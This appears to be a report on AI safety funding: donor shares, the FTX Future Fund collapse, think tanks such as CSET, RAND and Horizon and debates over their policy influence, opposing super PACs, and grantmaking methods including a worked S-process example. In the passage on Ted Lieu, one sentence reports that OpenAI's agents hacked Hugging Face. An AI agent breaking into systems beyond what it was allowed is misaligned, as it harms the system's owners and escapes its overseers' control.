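Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit whose interests include AI misuse and cooperation between AI systems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences. Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, has promised the GTR fund €50 million over three to seven years. In August 2026, the Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects.

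Coefficient's $409 million was 72 percent of the 2025 total. Its projected share for 2026 is 54 percent, but much of that drop depends on optimistic figures for other funders. Manifund's figure of $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is nearly twice the $130 million of AI resilience grants that the foundation has described, and the $200 million for Longview was a target on a web page that Longview has since taken down. If the foundation gives $130 million and Longview gives the same amount as in 2025, Coefficient's share will be about 63 percent.

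The 2025 figure counts $1.75 million twice because the Tactical Opportunities Fund made those grants through Manifund, and both rows include them. Removing the duplicate changes Coefficient's share by less than half a percentage point.

The overlaps matter a little more in 2026 because Moskovitz also gives through other funders. He is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient staff, puts Good Ventures' own AI grants in 2026 at around $1 billion. Adding the other two sums would bring the couple's share to about 56 percent of the 2026 total.

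A larger problem is that Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund that supports effective altruism groups and work on several kinds of global catastrophe. (Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.) Only some of that money helps AI safety, and nobody outside Coefficient can say how much. Without the $85 million, Coefficient's share in 2025 falls to 67 percent.

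By contrast, unpublished grants mean that Coefficient Giving's database understates its funding. The database shows $324 million for its main AI fund in 2025, less than the $351 million Coefficient says it committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. Coefficient also reports more than 200 technical safety grants, apparently all made in 2025, while the database lists only 189 grants of any kind for that fund that year. The $351 million seems to leave out policy work, so the full amount may be even higher.

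The table also leaves out money from other donors. It has no row for the Future of Life Institute, whose published list of 2025 grants totals $7.1 million, according to Manifund, well below the grant total in the institute's accounts. Astralis has no 2025 figure, although it distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If we add the institute's listed grants, assume $20 million for Astralis, and count only Coefficient's main AI fund, Coefficient's share drops to about 64 percent. A fair estimate of its 2025 share is between three-fifths and three-quarters.

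Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna provided over $200 million of the just over $1 billion that Coefficient directed in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had earlier given more than $300 million on Coefficient's advice, mostly to global health, so their share of the AI money is probably smaller than their share of the total. Even if they had paid for a fifth of the AI grants, Good Ventures would have provided 58 percent of the money in the 2025 column.

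Older estimates of AI safety spending are useful only as history. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the total at about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that the movement spent $40 million in 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. These estimates used narrower definitions than Manifund does, but that can't explain such large growth. In August 2026, Coefficient committed almost nine times the 80,000 Hours estimate for all of 2019.

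### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, the field seemed about to gain a second donor as large as Good Ventures. In February, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund to support work on AI, pandemics and other matters affecting humanity's long-term future. The fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and said it might give as much as $1 billion.

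By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, by its own count, and by September it had committed about $160 million. Much of this had nothing to do with AI. An outside estimate based on its grants list puts AI safety funding at about $32 million up to August. The largest AI safety grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for work on alignment theory at Cornell University.

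In early November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money and found that the exchange could not pay them. It had passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its promises, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023.

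People who were still waiting for their grants got nothing. Those who had already received money risked having to return it, even if they had spent it on salaries. US bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before it filed. The estate can also try to reclaim gifts made up to two years before the filing if the company was already insolvent when it made them.

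Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to pay back the $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022. FTX's lawyers demanded records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received $6.5 million. The Alignment Research Center, which was then developing tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, decided to return its $1.25 million because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers.

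Existing donors filled part of the gap left by FTX. Open Philanthropy invited stranded grantees to apply for funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which relied on Tallinn, raised its giving from roughly $18 million in 2022 to $33 million in 2023. Five new grant programmes also opened in 2023, but they had less than $10 million between them, some of it also from Tallinn. Nobody replaced the hundreds of millions of dollars a year that the field had been expecting from FTX.

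Smaller applicants felt the shortage most. In September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund said it would be short by about $450,000 a month over the next six months. According to one estimate from that summer, the main funders would give 30 percent less to AI safety in 2023 than in 2022. The drop was probably smaller, because the estimate seems to have understated what Open Philanthropy would give.

FTX was an unusually risky donor. Its founder's wealth depended on one young company and on tokens that company had created, and the Future Fund had no endowment to keep it going. Good Ventures has made grants for 15 years, and nothing suggests its money could disappear in a week.

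A slower decline would still hurt, because how much Open Philanthropy gives depends on one couple's wealth. In 2023, Open Philanthropy told GiveWell what it planned to give to the charities GiveWell recommends, and GiveWell did not expect the support to continue after 2025. It did continue, partly because Good Ventures had more money available by then. A fall in the couple's wealth could likewise reduce funding for AI safety. The couple also plan to give away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes, so this source of money will eventually run out.

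### Why few new donors came before 2026

Most very rich people give little to anything. According to Coefficient Giving, three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires have given away less than 5 percent of their wealth, and donors often say this is because they doubt they can find outstanding things to fund. That doubt must have been stronger in AI safety than in most fields. Until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, donors had to pay for protection against machines that did not exist and accept that no one could measure the results. Berger told Smith that people used to find Coefficient's interest in the subject "really weird".

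Interested donors also had little help. Coefficient spent its early years learning to give away Moskovitz and Tuna's money, and only began working with other donors in earnest in 2024. The team that works with them grew from two people to ten in 2025. Tuna says donors are increasingly reluctant to start a foundation and write a strategy from scratch. Until recently, large donors to AI safety more or less had to do both.

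The collapse of FTX probably put off some potential donors as well. Bankman-Fried had been the best-known donor in the effective altruism movement, which supplies many AI safety organisations with staff and money. Berger says the effective altruism label now has "a lot of baggage", though nobody has measured how many gifts the field lost as a result.

Some promised money also failed to arrive. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that it did, and the announcement is no longer on the fund's website.

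Coefficient Giving has been trying to recruit more donors, and by October 2025 it was advising more than 20 people who gave significant amounts to AI safety. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that others should give too, noting that philanthropists spent about $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, which it estimates was about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. Manifund's total for 2026 would reduce that ratio to between 5 and 8. The comparison is not a strong argument for giving to AI safety, because it doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve in either field.

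Coefficient says it can usually offer outside donors grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. One reason it gives is that Good Ventures chooses not to fund some good projects, such as certain conservative policy groups. Another is that many grantees, especially those trying to influence policy, don't want to depend on a single donor. A European think tank, for example, will have more credibility with European funders.

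Many of Coefficient's top grantees want Good Ventures to provide less than half of their money. Suppose a think tank caps Good Ventures' share at exactly half. If a new donor gives it $1, Good Ventures can give it another $1, which it would otherwise have spent on its next-best grant. If a dollar does 1 unit of good at the next-best grant and 1.5 at the think tank, the new donor's dollar produces 1.5 units and moving the Good Ventures dollar adds 0.5, for a total of 2. For the total to reach 5 this way, the think tank would have to do three times as much good per dollar as the next-best grant.

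The lower end of Coefficient's range therefore seems plausible. The upper end requires either an exceptional grantee or a project that Good Ventures won't fund at all. Coefficient gives no calculation for the range, and it is trying to attract donors. It also made the claim before its giving passed $1 billion a year, so the multiple may have changed.

Coefficient's best argument for having more donors comes from its own mistakes. It says it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more productive. It gave that work only $46 million in 2024, then $157 million in 2025. In the meantime, JueYan Zhang's Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for some of the research Coefficient had missed, and Coefficient says it is glad he did. When one organisation provides most of a field's money, a misjudgement like this can hold back the whole field for a year or more. Zhang could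 help because he was making his own decisions, and new donors who simply follow Coefficient's advice won't do much to prevent such delays.

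## How did donors build policy think tanks, and what influence did they gain?

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy promised $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. That was more than Open Philanthropy would spend on technical safety research in all of 2024. CSET was to advise the US government on AI and other technologies that affect national security. By 2021 its founding director was working on technology policy in the White House. Open Philanthropy later funded AI policy work at the research organisation RAND and a fellowship that places staff in Congress. By 2023 critics were accusing Open Philanthropy of steering American AI policy.

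### CSET and its staff

Open Philanthropy explained the grant in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected officials to face growing demands to act if AI kept improving quickly, and it thought the details of their response could matter a great deal. It wanted them to have good advice by then. It also thought national security officials cared too much about keeping a technological lead over rival countries. A lead does nothing to prevent accidents, and chasing one single-mindedly could make an arms race more dangerous.

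Open Philanthropy also worried that so little was known about advanced AI that useful advice might not be possible yet. Another concern was that CSET might draw attention to the subject and bring on regulation too early, which Open Philanthropy thought could do harm, though critics would later accuse the funder of pushing for regulation.

Much of the case for the grant rested on Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, who had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation, IARPA. He hired people with similar backgrounds. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology at its open-source unit, and Michael Sulmeyer had planned cyber policy at the Pentagon. Open Philanthropy described seven other founding staff, of whom only Helen Toner, who later joined OpenAI's board, had worked for Open Philanthropy.

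CSET says that by its third year it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. The White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and a national commission on AI had all cited its research. Former staff now worked for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, which CSET also counted as a success because preparing people for government was one of its aims.

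Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, which brought its total to $101.9 million. That averages about $14.5 million a year from 2019 to 2025. Other donors gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation, whose money comes from an older technology fortune, gave $275,000 for one year in 2024, according to the foundation's *Georgetown University*.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy said it would need to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He joined the White House in March 2021, and Open Philanthropy made the $38.9 million grant five months later. By then it evidently trusted the institution as well as its founder.

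Matheny brought a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, into the White House to work on AI policy, according to documents described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy, which had helped build his policy career, wasn't paying for his work in the White House.

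### RAND, Horizon and the smaller institutes

Matheny became head of RAND in July 2022. RAND has advised the US military since the 1940s, and its research ranges from schools to nuclear strategy. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million that October, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. Three later gifts, of $2.5 million, $6 million and $2.5 million, brought the total to $27 million by May 2025.

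Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how RAND would spend all five gifts. He put the money into training people for technology policy jobs, a research fund, RAND's graduate school, a centre for the study of China and a centre on technology and security. RAND's income comes mainly from government contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, so it could survive without these gifts. CSET would have had to shrink drastically without such gifts.

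The Horizon Institute for Public Service supplies staff rather than reports, paying the salaries of fellows who spend a year or more in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank. Congress has few staff who understand AI, and an office that takes a fellow gets one for free. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows.

Three senators were leading the work on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and by October 2023 each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Matheny sat on Horizon's board, and its director would not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

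Several smaller institutes do similar work. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and trains researchers through fellowships. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy writes analysis and recommendations for policymakers, and the Institute for Law & AI works on legal questions such as who should be liable when an AI system causes harm. The Astralis Foundation funds the law institute's European team, according to Manifund.

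The donors' share of these budgets is harder to establish than their share of CSET's, but grant sizes give some idea of how much one funder can matter. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, offered $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. A grant near the top of that range could pay most of the salaries at an institute with ten staff.

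Larger think tanks can draw on more donors. The Center for a New American Security, which works mainly on defence, has taken several Open Philanthropy grants, including one in 2020 for work by Paul Scharre. Scharre later argued for licensing advanced AI. The think tank says it takes money from a broad range of sources and has no institutional position on policy.

### The "billionaire-backed network"

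In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 Politico investigation of this funding, Bordelon (2023) described a network of fellows and think tanks pushing Congress to focus on whether future AI might threaten human survival. Critics he cited said this focus on distant dangers would draw attention away from present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and the loss of privacy. They also said the rules the network favoured would protect the leading AI companies from competition.

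The second complaint was mostly about licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to build advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said only a few companies could comply, which would entrench them further. Open Philanthropy had ties to two of those companies. It had given OpenAI $30 million, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grant and recommended the early gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just become a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic.

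Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He said it was misguided to think that the funder or its grantees were motivated by money. He argued that rules for the most advanced models would apply to companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, not to start-ups with less dangerous systems.

Raji and Levine were partly talking about different companies. A start-up that builds a tutoring app would never need a licence, so it would gain a little on its larger rivals. One that wanted to build a better model than OpenAI's would need a licence, and would have less money than OpenAI for lawyers and testing. The effect on competition therefore depends on where lawmakers set the threshold and whether small companies try to cross it.

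OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to introduce it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". If Open Philanthropy's network was working for both companies, it is unclear which position it was supposed to take.

The objection to Horizon is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursues no policy goals, doesn't choose the offices where fellows work and doesn't screen applicants for their views on AI risk. Yet Open Philanthropy wrote in an August 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's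 interests in global catastrophic risks", while adding that the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview.

Other groups, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress, and the senators' offices said their own staff supervised the work. But someone who helps write an AI bill while paid indirectly by a donor with firm views on AI has a conflict of interest, whatever he or she believes. The former congressman David Skaggs called for full disclosure, which would at least let lawmakers take the conflict into account.

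Bordelon later said in an interview with Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, that Open Philanthropy's money had a "chilling effect". According to him, Washington policy experts who thought existential risk was getting too much attention did not want to say so on the record, because they might need the money. This charge is harder to test, since nobody can count the people who kept quiet. But Bordelon had also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees raised concerns about the organisation's AI work, so there was unease inside at least one grantee. RAND says that strict guidelines stop any funder from influencing its findings.

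### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required companies developing the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests, and directed NIST, a federal standards agency, to write guidelines for AI safety. In December, Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting the order.

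RAND had access to the Biden White House, where Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had both recently worked. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped with it. According to Politico, which the letter cites, RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in the fourth section.

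RAND described its part more modestly, with a spokesman saying it had made initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements can all be true, since Matheny may have been speaking about his staff's work. The disagreement is over who had the ideas. Liberty Nation quoted an AI researcher, whom Politico did not name, as saying that an organisation that is the first to recommend key provisions has become an "influence operation" and is no longer just giving technical help.

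Cruz's best evidence came from comparing Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee with the order, which he said contained all six of Alstott's policy recommendations. But Alstott testified on 19 September, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when officials had presumably written much of it. Only dated drafts could show whether the White House took the ideas from RAND or Alstott recommended in public what he knew the White House was planning. Some of the ideas were also already common. In July 2023, for example, leading AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

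The order also left out licensing of advanced AI, the policy that critics feared most. In April 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND, Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He told recipients it was not a RAND report, and a RAND spokesman later said it was not yet final. The order, issued that October, required companies to report on their models but not to get permission to build them. It also had sections on civil rights, workers and privacy, so concern about catastrophe had not displaced attention to present harms, at least in this document.

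Connecting the donors to the order's text is harder still. Matheny was worried about dangerous technologies before Open Philanthropy funded CSET, which is one reason Open Philanthropy chose him. The money gave people who already held these views more colleagues and more time. As the Washington Examiner points out, donors often pick people who agree with them, and some critics say this still gives the preferences of the rich more weight in policy debates. RAND probably shaped the reporting rules, and Open Philanthropy's gift may have helped it do so, but no public evidence shows that the order would have been different without the gift. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

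The Biden administration's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China are a second case. The news outlet Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of these controls. The Washington Examiner noted that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which urged Trump's officials in 2025 to keep export controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

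There is stronger evidence than in RAND's case that a CSET alumnus, Buchanan, influenced the chip controls, but weaker evidence that he did so for a donor. Anthropic's letter came about four years after he entered the White House, and many people with no link to the company wanted to keep advanced chips from China. The controls also fit poorly with Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding CSET. In 2019 it had warned against pursuing technological superiority, which chip controls are largely meant to preserve.

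### What the other side spends

In 2024 a looser, opposing coalition began campaigning against strict rules for advanced AI. Politico reported that it included IBM, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch, and that it was winning.

Much of the new money since then has gone into elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising but can't give money directly to candidates. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* describes $100 million super PACs campaigning against AI laws in 2025, led by Leading the Future. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In March 2026 a group called Innovation Council Action said it planned to spend at least another $100 million supporting President Trump's AI agenda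 in the midterm elections, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Power Players Plot $100 Million War Chest For Trump's AI Agenda* (2026). The investor David Sacks, who was then leaving his job as Trump's AI adviser, supports the group.

| | Amount | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Open Philanthropy to CSET | $101.9 million | 2019–2025 |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND, AI gifts | $27 million | 2023–2025 |
| Open Philanthropy for the first Horizon fellows | about $3 million | 2022 |
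| Leading the Future | about $100 million | from 2025 |
| Innovation Council Action, planned | at least $100 million | 2026 |
| Anthropic to Public First Action | $20 million | by April 2026 |

The three Open Philanthropy rows add up to about $132 million over seven years, or $19 million a year. If Innovation Council Action raises what it plans, it and Leading the Future will have about $200 million for a single two-year election cycle, roughly five times as much per year. The comparison is rough because the first total leaves out later Horizon money and Coefficient's grants to other policy groups, and the second leaves out what companies spend on registered lobbyists. Innovation Council Action keeps its donors secret, so it is unclear how much of its money will come from the AI industry.

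A charity such as CSET may not support or oppose candidates, and its reports are useful only if officials choose to read them, whereas a super PAC can make a politician afraid of losing. According to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter that cites federal election filings, an affiliate of Leading the Future spent more than $4.4 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. That is about one and a half times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows.

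The industry campaign has also reached social media. A marketing agency working for Build American AI, a sister group of Leading the Future, offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video presenting China's AI progress as a threat, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*.

People who favour regulation now have political committees too, and some of their money is just as hard to trace. Public First Action supports AI safeguards and funds three super PACs. Its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million on condition that none of it was used to influence federal elections. By April 2026 the group had given the super PACs at least $5.5 million, which must have come from other donors that it refuses to name. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* points out that the group asks AI companies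 to be more open.

Technology executives can also influence policy directly, at almost no cost. In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI that gave the government no mandatory powers. The White House had already invited the heads of five AI companies to the ceremony when a few last-minute phone calls stopped it, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, writes that Musk, Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly persuaded Trump to drop the order. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* quotes Sacks as saying that the version Trump signed in June "expressly forbids" a licensing system. No one has shown that RAND's staff had that kind of influence over Biden's order.

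### The charge returns in 2026

The accusation of a hidden network came back in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". The next day, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge about organisations that publish warnings about AI.

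The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most detailed case that effective altruists coordinated calls to slow AI. Its article *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traced the backers of an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. The nonprofits Guidelight and Encode helped organise the letter. The newspaper found that one of Guidelight's leaders used to work for Longview Philanthropy, and that Encode takes money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

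These links are real, and readers of the letter may well want to know about them. But much of the evidence consists of old jobs, shared donors and accounts on an effective altruism website, which show that people knew each other but not that they planned a campaign. The newspaper also says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but Max Tegmark has run it since it began.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has evaluated grants for donors in this field, disagrees with the theory that AI companies spread fear to win favourable rules. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, he argues that if this were their aim, they would not discourage their own employees from talking about the danger. This is a fair answer to the claim that the alarm is marketing, but it reveals little about what donors want. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic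 Foundation".

Berger has been open about wanting to supply people to government. He told Smith that the experts philanthropy now funds are "the kinds of people who could then get hired by the regulators". In 2026, Coefficient hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

Congressman Ted Lieu's record shows that events may matter much more than either side's money. In 2023 he said that advanced AI had "freaked out" even him, and he called for regulation. A year later, with the industry campaign under way, he told Politico that he needed to know what the threat was before he could legislate. In July 2026 he introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The Stanford Review notes that Anthropic ranks second among his campaign contributors. But Lieu explained the bill by saying that the danger was "no longer theoretical",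 and the hack had given him a concrete example of the threat he had asked about in 2024.

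## How do funders decide who gets money?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still makes most of its decisions by having a staff member study a possible grantee and argue for a sum, as Luke Muehlhauser did for the CSET grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a dozen part-time evaluators to rate applicants numerically and uses software to turn the ratings into grants. Manifund gives individuals small budgets to spend as they see fit. Schmidt Sciences invites academic proposals, much as a government science agency does.

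### Staff investigation at Coefficient Giving

A Coefficient grant can start in three ways. Someone answers a public call, an existing grantee needs its funding renewed, or Coefficient's staff decide that an organisation ought to exist and look for a founder. Staff have been putting more effort into finding founders because they see needs that no good applicant has offered to meet, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and technology for checking whether countries or companies are keeping to an agreement about AI.

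One grantmaker then takes charge of the case as its primary investigator. The investigator talks to the applicant, examines the plan and the budget, and often reshapes the proposal. In 2026 this frequently means making it bigger. According to Coefficient Giving, its grantmakers encouraged Redwood Research and Epoch AI to submit larger plans. Investigators can also draw on private information about how earlier grants turned out. A project has to do enough good to justify the grant, and how much is enough depends on what else the money could achieve.

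The next step is approval, which for a typical grant now requires active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. Staff changed the approval structure and removed other steps to speed up grantmaking, especially for proposals that were clearly good enough. After approval, Good Ventures or another donor pays the grant.

Coefficient highlights the $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute as an example of its faster procedure. Staff approved the money 12 days after their first conversation about it. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, so staff didn't need long to assess his ability. A founder without a reputation would presumably wait longer. Coefficient promises decisions within three months for two open public calls.

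With only one approver, fewer colleagues can catch a mistake, and the grants have become larger at the same time. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The $160 million for Resolution is about 93 times the average grant from Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025. But a grantee that waits six months for an answer may lose the people it wanted to hire, and a second or third approver usually knows less about the case than the investigator does.

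In September 2026 Coefficient also opened Project Tailwind, a call for people who want to found AI safety organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million to start, and $20 million to $200 million or more for projects ready to grow. Manifund notes that Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that look AI-generated.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes grant recommendations through its "S-process", in which the "S" stands for simulation. Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the method, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*. A donor can use it to see where his money would go if he trusted one adviser more and another less, before he commits to anything.

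SFF works with its funders to choose the evaluators, called recommenders. The 2026 main round had twelve, with six on the Main Track and three each on the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The Freedom Track covers ways to stop AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track covers ways to use AI to help people who have little power. All twelve evaluators could consider every eligible application.

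Each evaluator estimates what a further dollar would be worth to an applicant, given how much money it already has. In an early version of the software, evaluators entered the value of the first dollar, the amount at which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve between them. For example, if the value falls in a straight line from 10 for the first dollar to zero at $400,000, the dollar that takes the applicant past $200,000 is worth 5. The evaluators meet several times, argue about the applicants they disagree on, and revise their curves.

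The software then distributes the money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four SFF rounds, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators take turns giving to whichever applicant they value most at that moment.

#### A worked example: $300,000

A funder has $300,000 and two evaluators, Ana and Ben, who direct $150,000 each. A testing lab, a policy group and a training course have each asked for $150,000. The table shows how much Ana and Ben think a dollar would be worth to each applicant in each $50,000 block of funding.

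| | Ana: lab | Ana: policy | Ana: course | Ben: lab | Ben: policy | Ben: course |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First $50,000 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Second $50,000 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Third $50,000 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Ana goes first and gives the lab its first $50,000 block, which she values at 10. Ben gives the policy group its first block, which he values at 9. Ana then gives the lab its second block, which she values at 8, and Ben gives the policy group its second, which he values at 7. Ana now values the lab's third block at 6 and the course's first block at 7, so she funds the course. Ben gives his last $50,000 to the policy group because he values its third block at 5 and the lab's at 4. The lab ends up with $100,000, the policy group with $150,000 and the course with $50,000.

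Ben thinks the course is worthless, but he has no veto. If he and Ana had averaged their values and spent the $300,000 jointly, the lab and the policy group would have received $150,000 each and the course nothing. The S-process therefore helps applicants who have one keen supporter. Ana and Ben also don't need to use the same scale, since the software never compares her numbers with his.

Ben likes the lab too, but never pays for it, because Ana funds it first. An evaluator who expects this could understate how much he likes a popular applicant and save his budget for others. Mowshowitz accepts that people can game the system a little, but says they can't do so without being obvious.

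Now suppose the funder trusts Ana more, and gives her $200,000 to direct and Ben $100,000. Ben loses his last turn. Ana uses her extra turn to fund the lab's third block, which raises the lab's total to $150,000 and leaves the policy group with $100,000. In a real round, the funder also enters curves showing how much he values the next dollar each evaluator directs, and those curves determine the evaluators' budgets. He can adjust the grants at the end, and he makes the final decision on whether to pay them.

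#### What the evaluators disagree about

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) adds an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose curves are the average of the other evaluators' curves. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks each recommendation down by source. MIRI got $1.6 million, 97 percent of it from the Freedom Track's three evaluators and $46,000 from the Main Track's six. GovAI got nothing from the Main Track, but $431,000 of its $756,000 came from the artificial evaluator, presumably because many people thought fairly well of it and few put it first.

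The curves can also guide other donors once the fund has allocated its own budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reran the simulation with larger budgets to show what those donors could fund. If the fund had distributed another $5 million, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 more. If it had distributed another $15 million, METR would have received $1.21 million more.

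#### The 2026 main round

Manifund reports that SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in the 2026 main round, after estimating $14 million to $28 million. Most of the excess came from Moskovitz, though Tallinn's $34.1 million alone would have exceeded the estimate. The organisers had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million. Its three evaluators directed $31.2 million, an average of about $10.4 million each.

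SFF asks evaluators for about 30 hours of work. Even after a first filter, Mowshowitz had more than 200 applications, so reading for all 30 hours would have given him about nine minutes for each. He put in more time than that, as in earlier rounds, and still felt "starved for time". Some of the strain came from the rules, which required evaluators to deal with every application several times, whether or not they knew the subject.

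Another evaluator from the round complains in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process is slow and bad for both applicants and evaluators. The evaluator still calls the decisions "moderately good" and guesses that they achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. Both accounts come from evaluators judging decisions they helped make, so they are better evidence about the workload than about the quality of the grants.

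### Speculation Grants

Applications for the main round closed on 22 April 2026, and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September, more than five months later. Few small organisations can wait that long, so SFF gives around 40 people, called Speculators, a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve grants at any time of year. Most recipients have the money within a month of approval. The Speculators' combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million.

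Speculators also control who gets into the main round. Only a Speculation Grant guarantees an applicant a place, although an evaluator can occasionally admit one without it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. Most applicants the Speculators turn down never reach the evaluators, so this figure is not a success rate.

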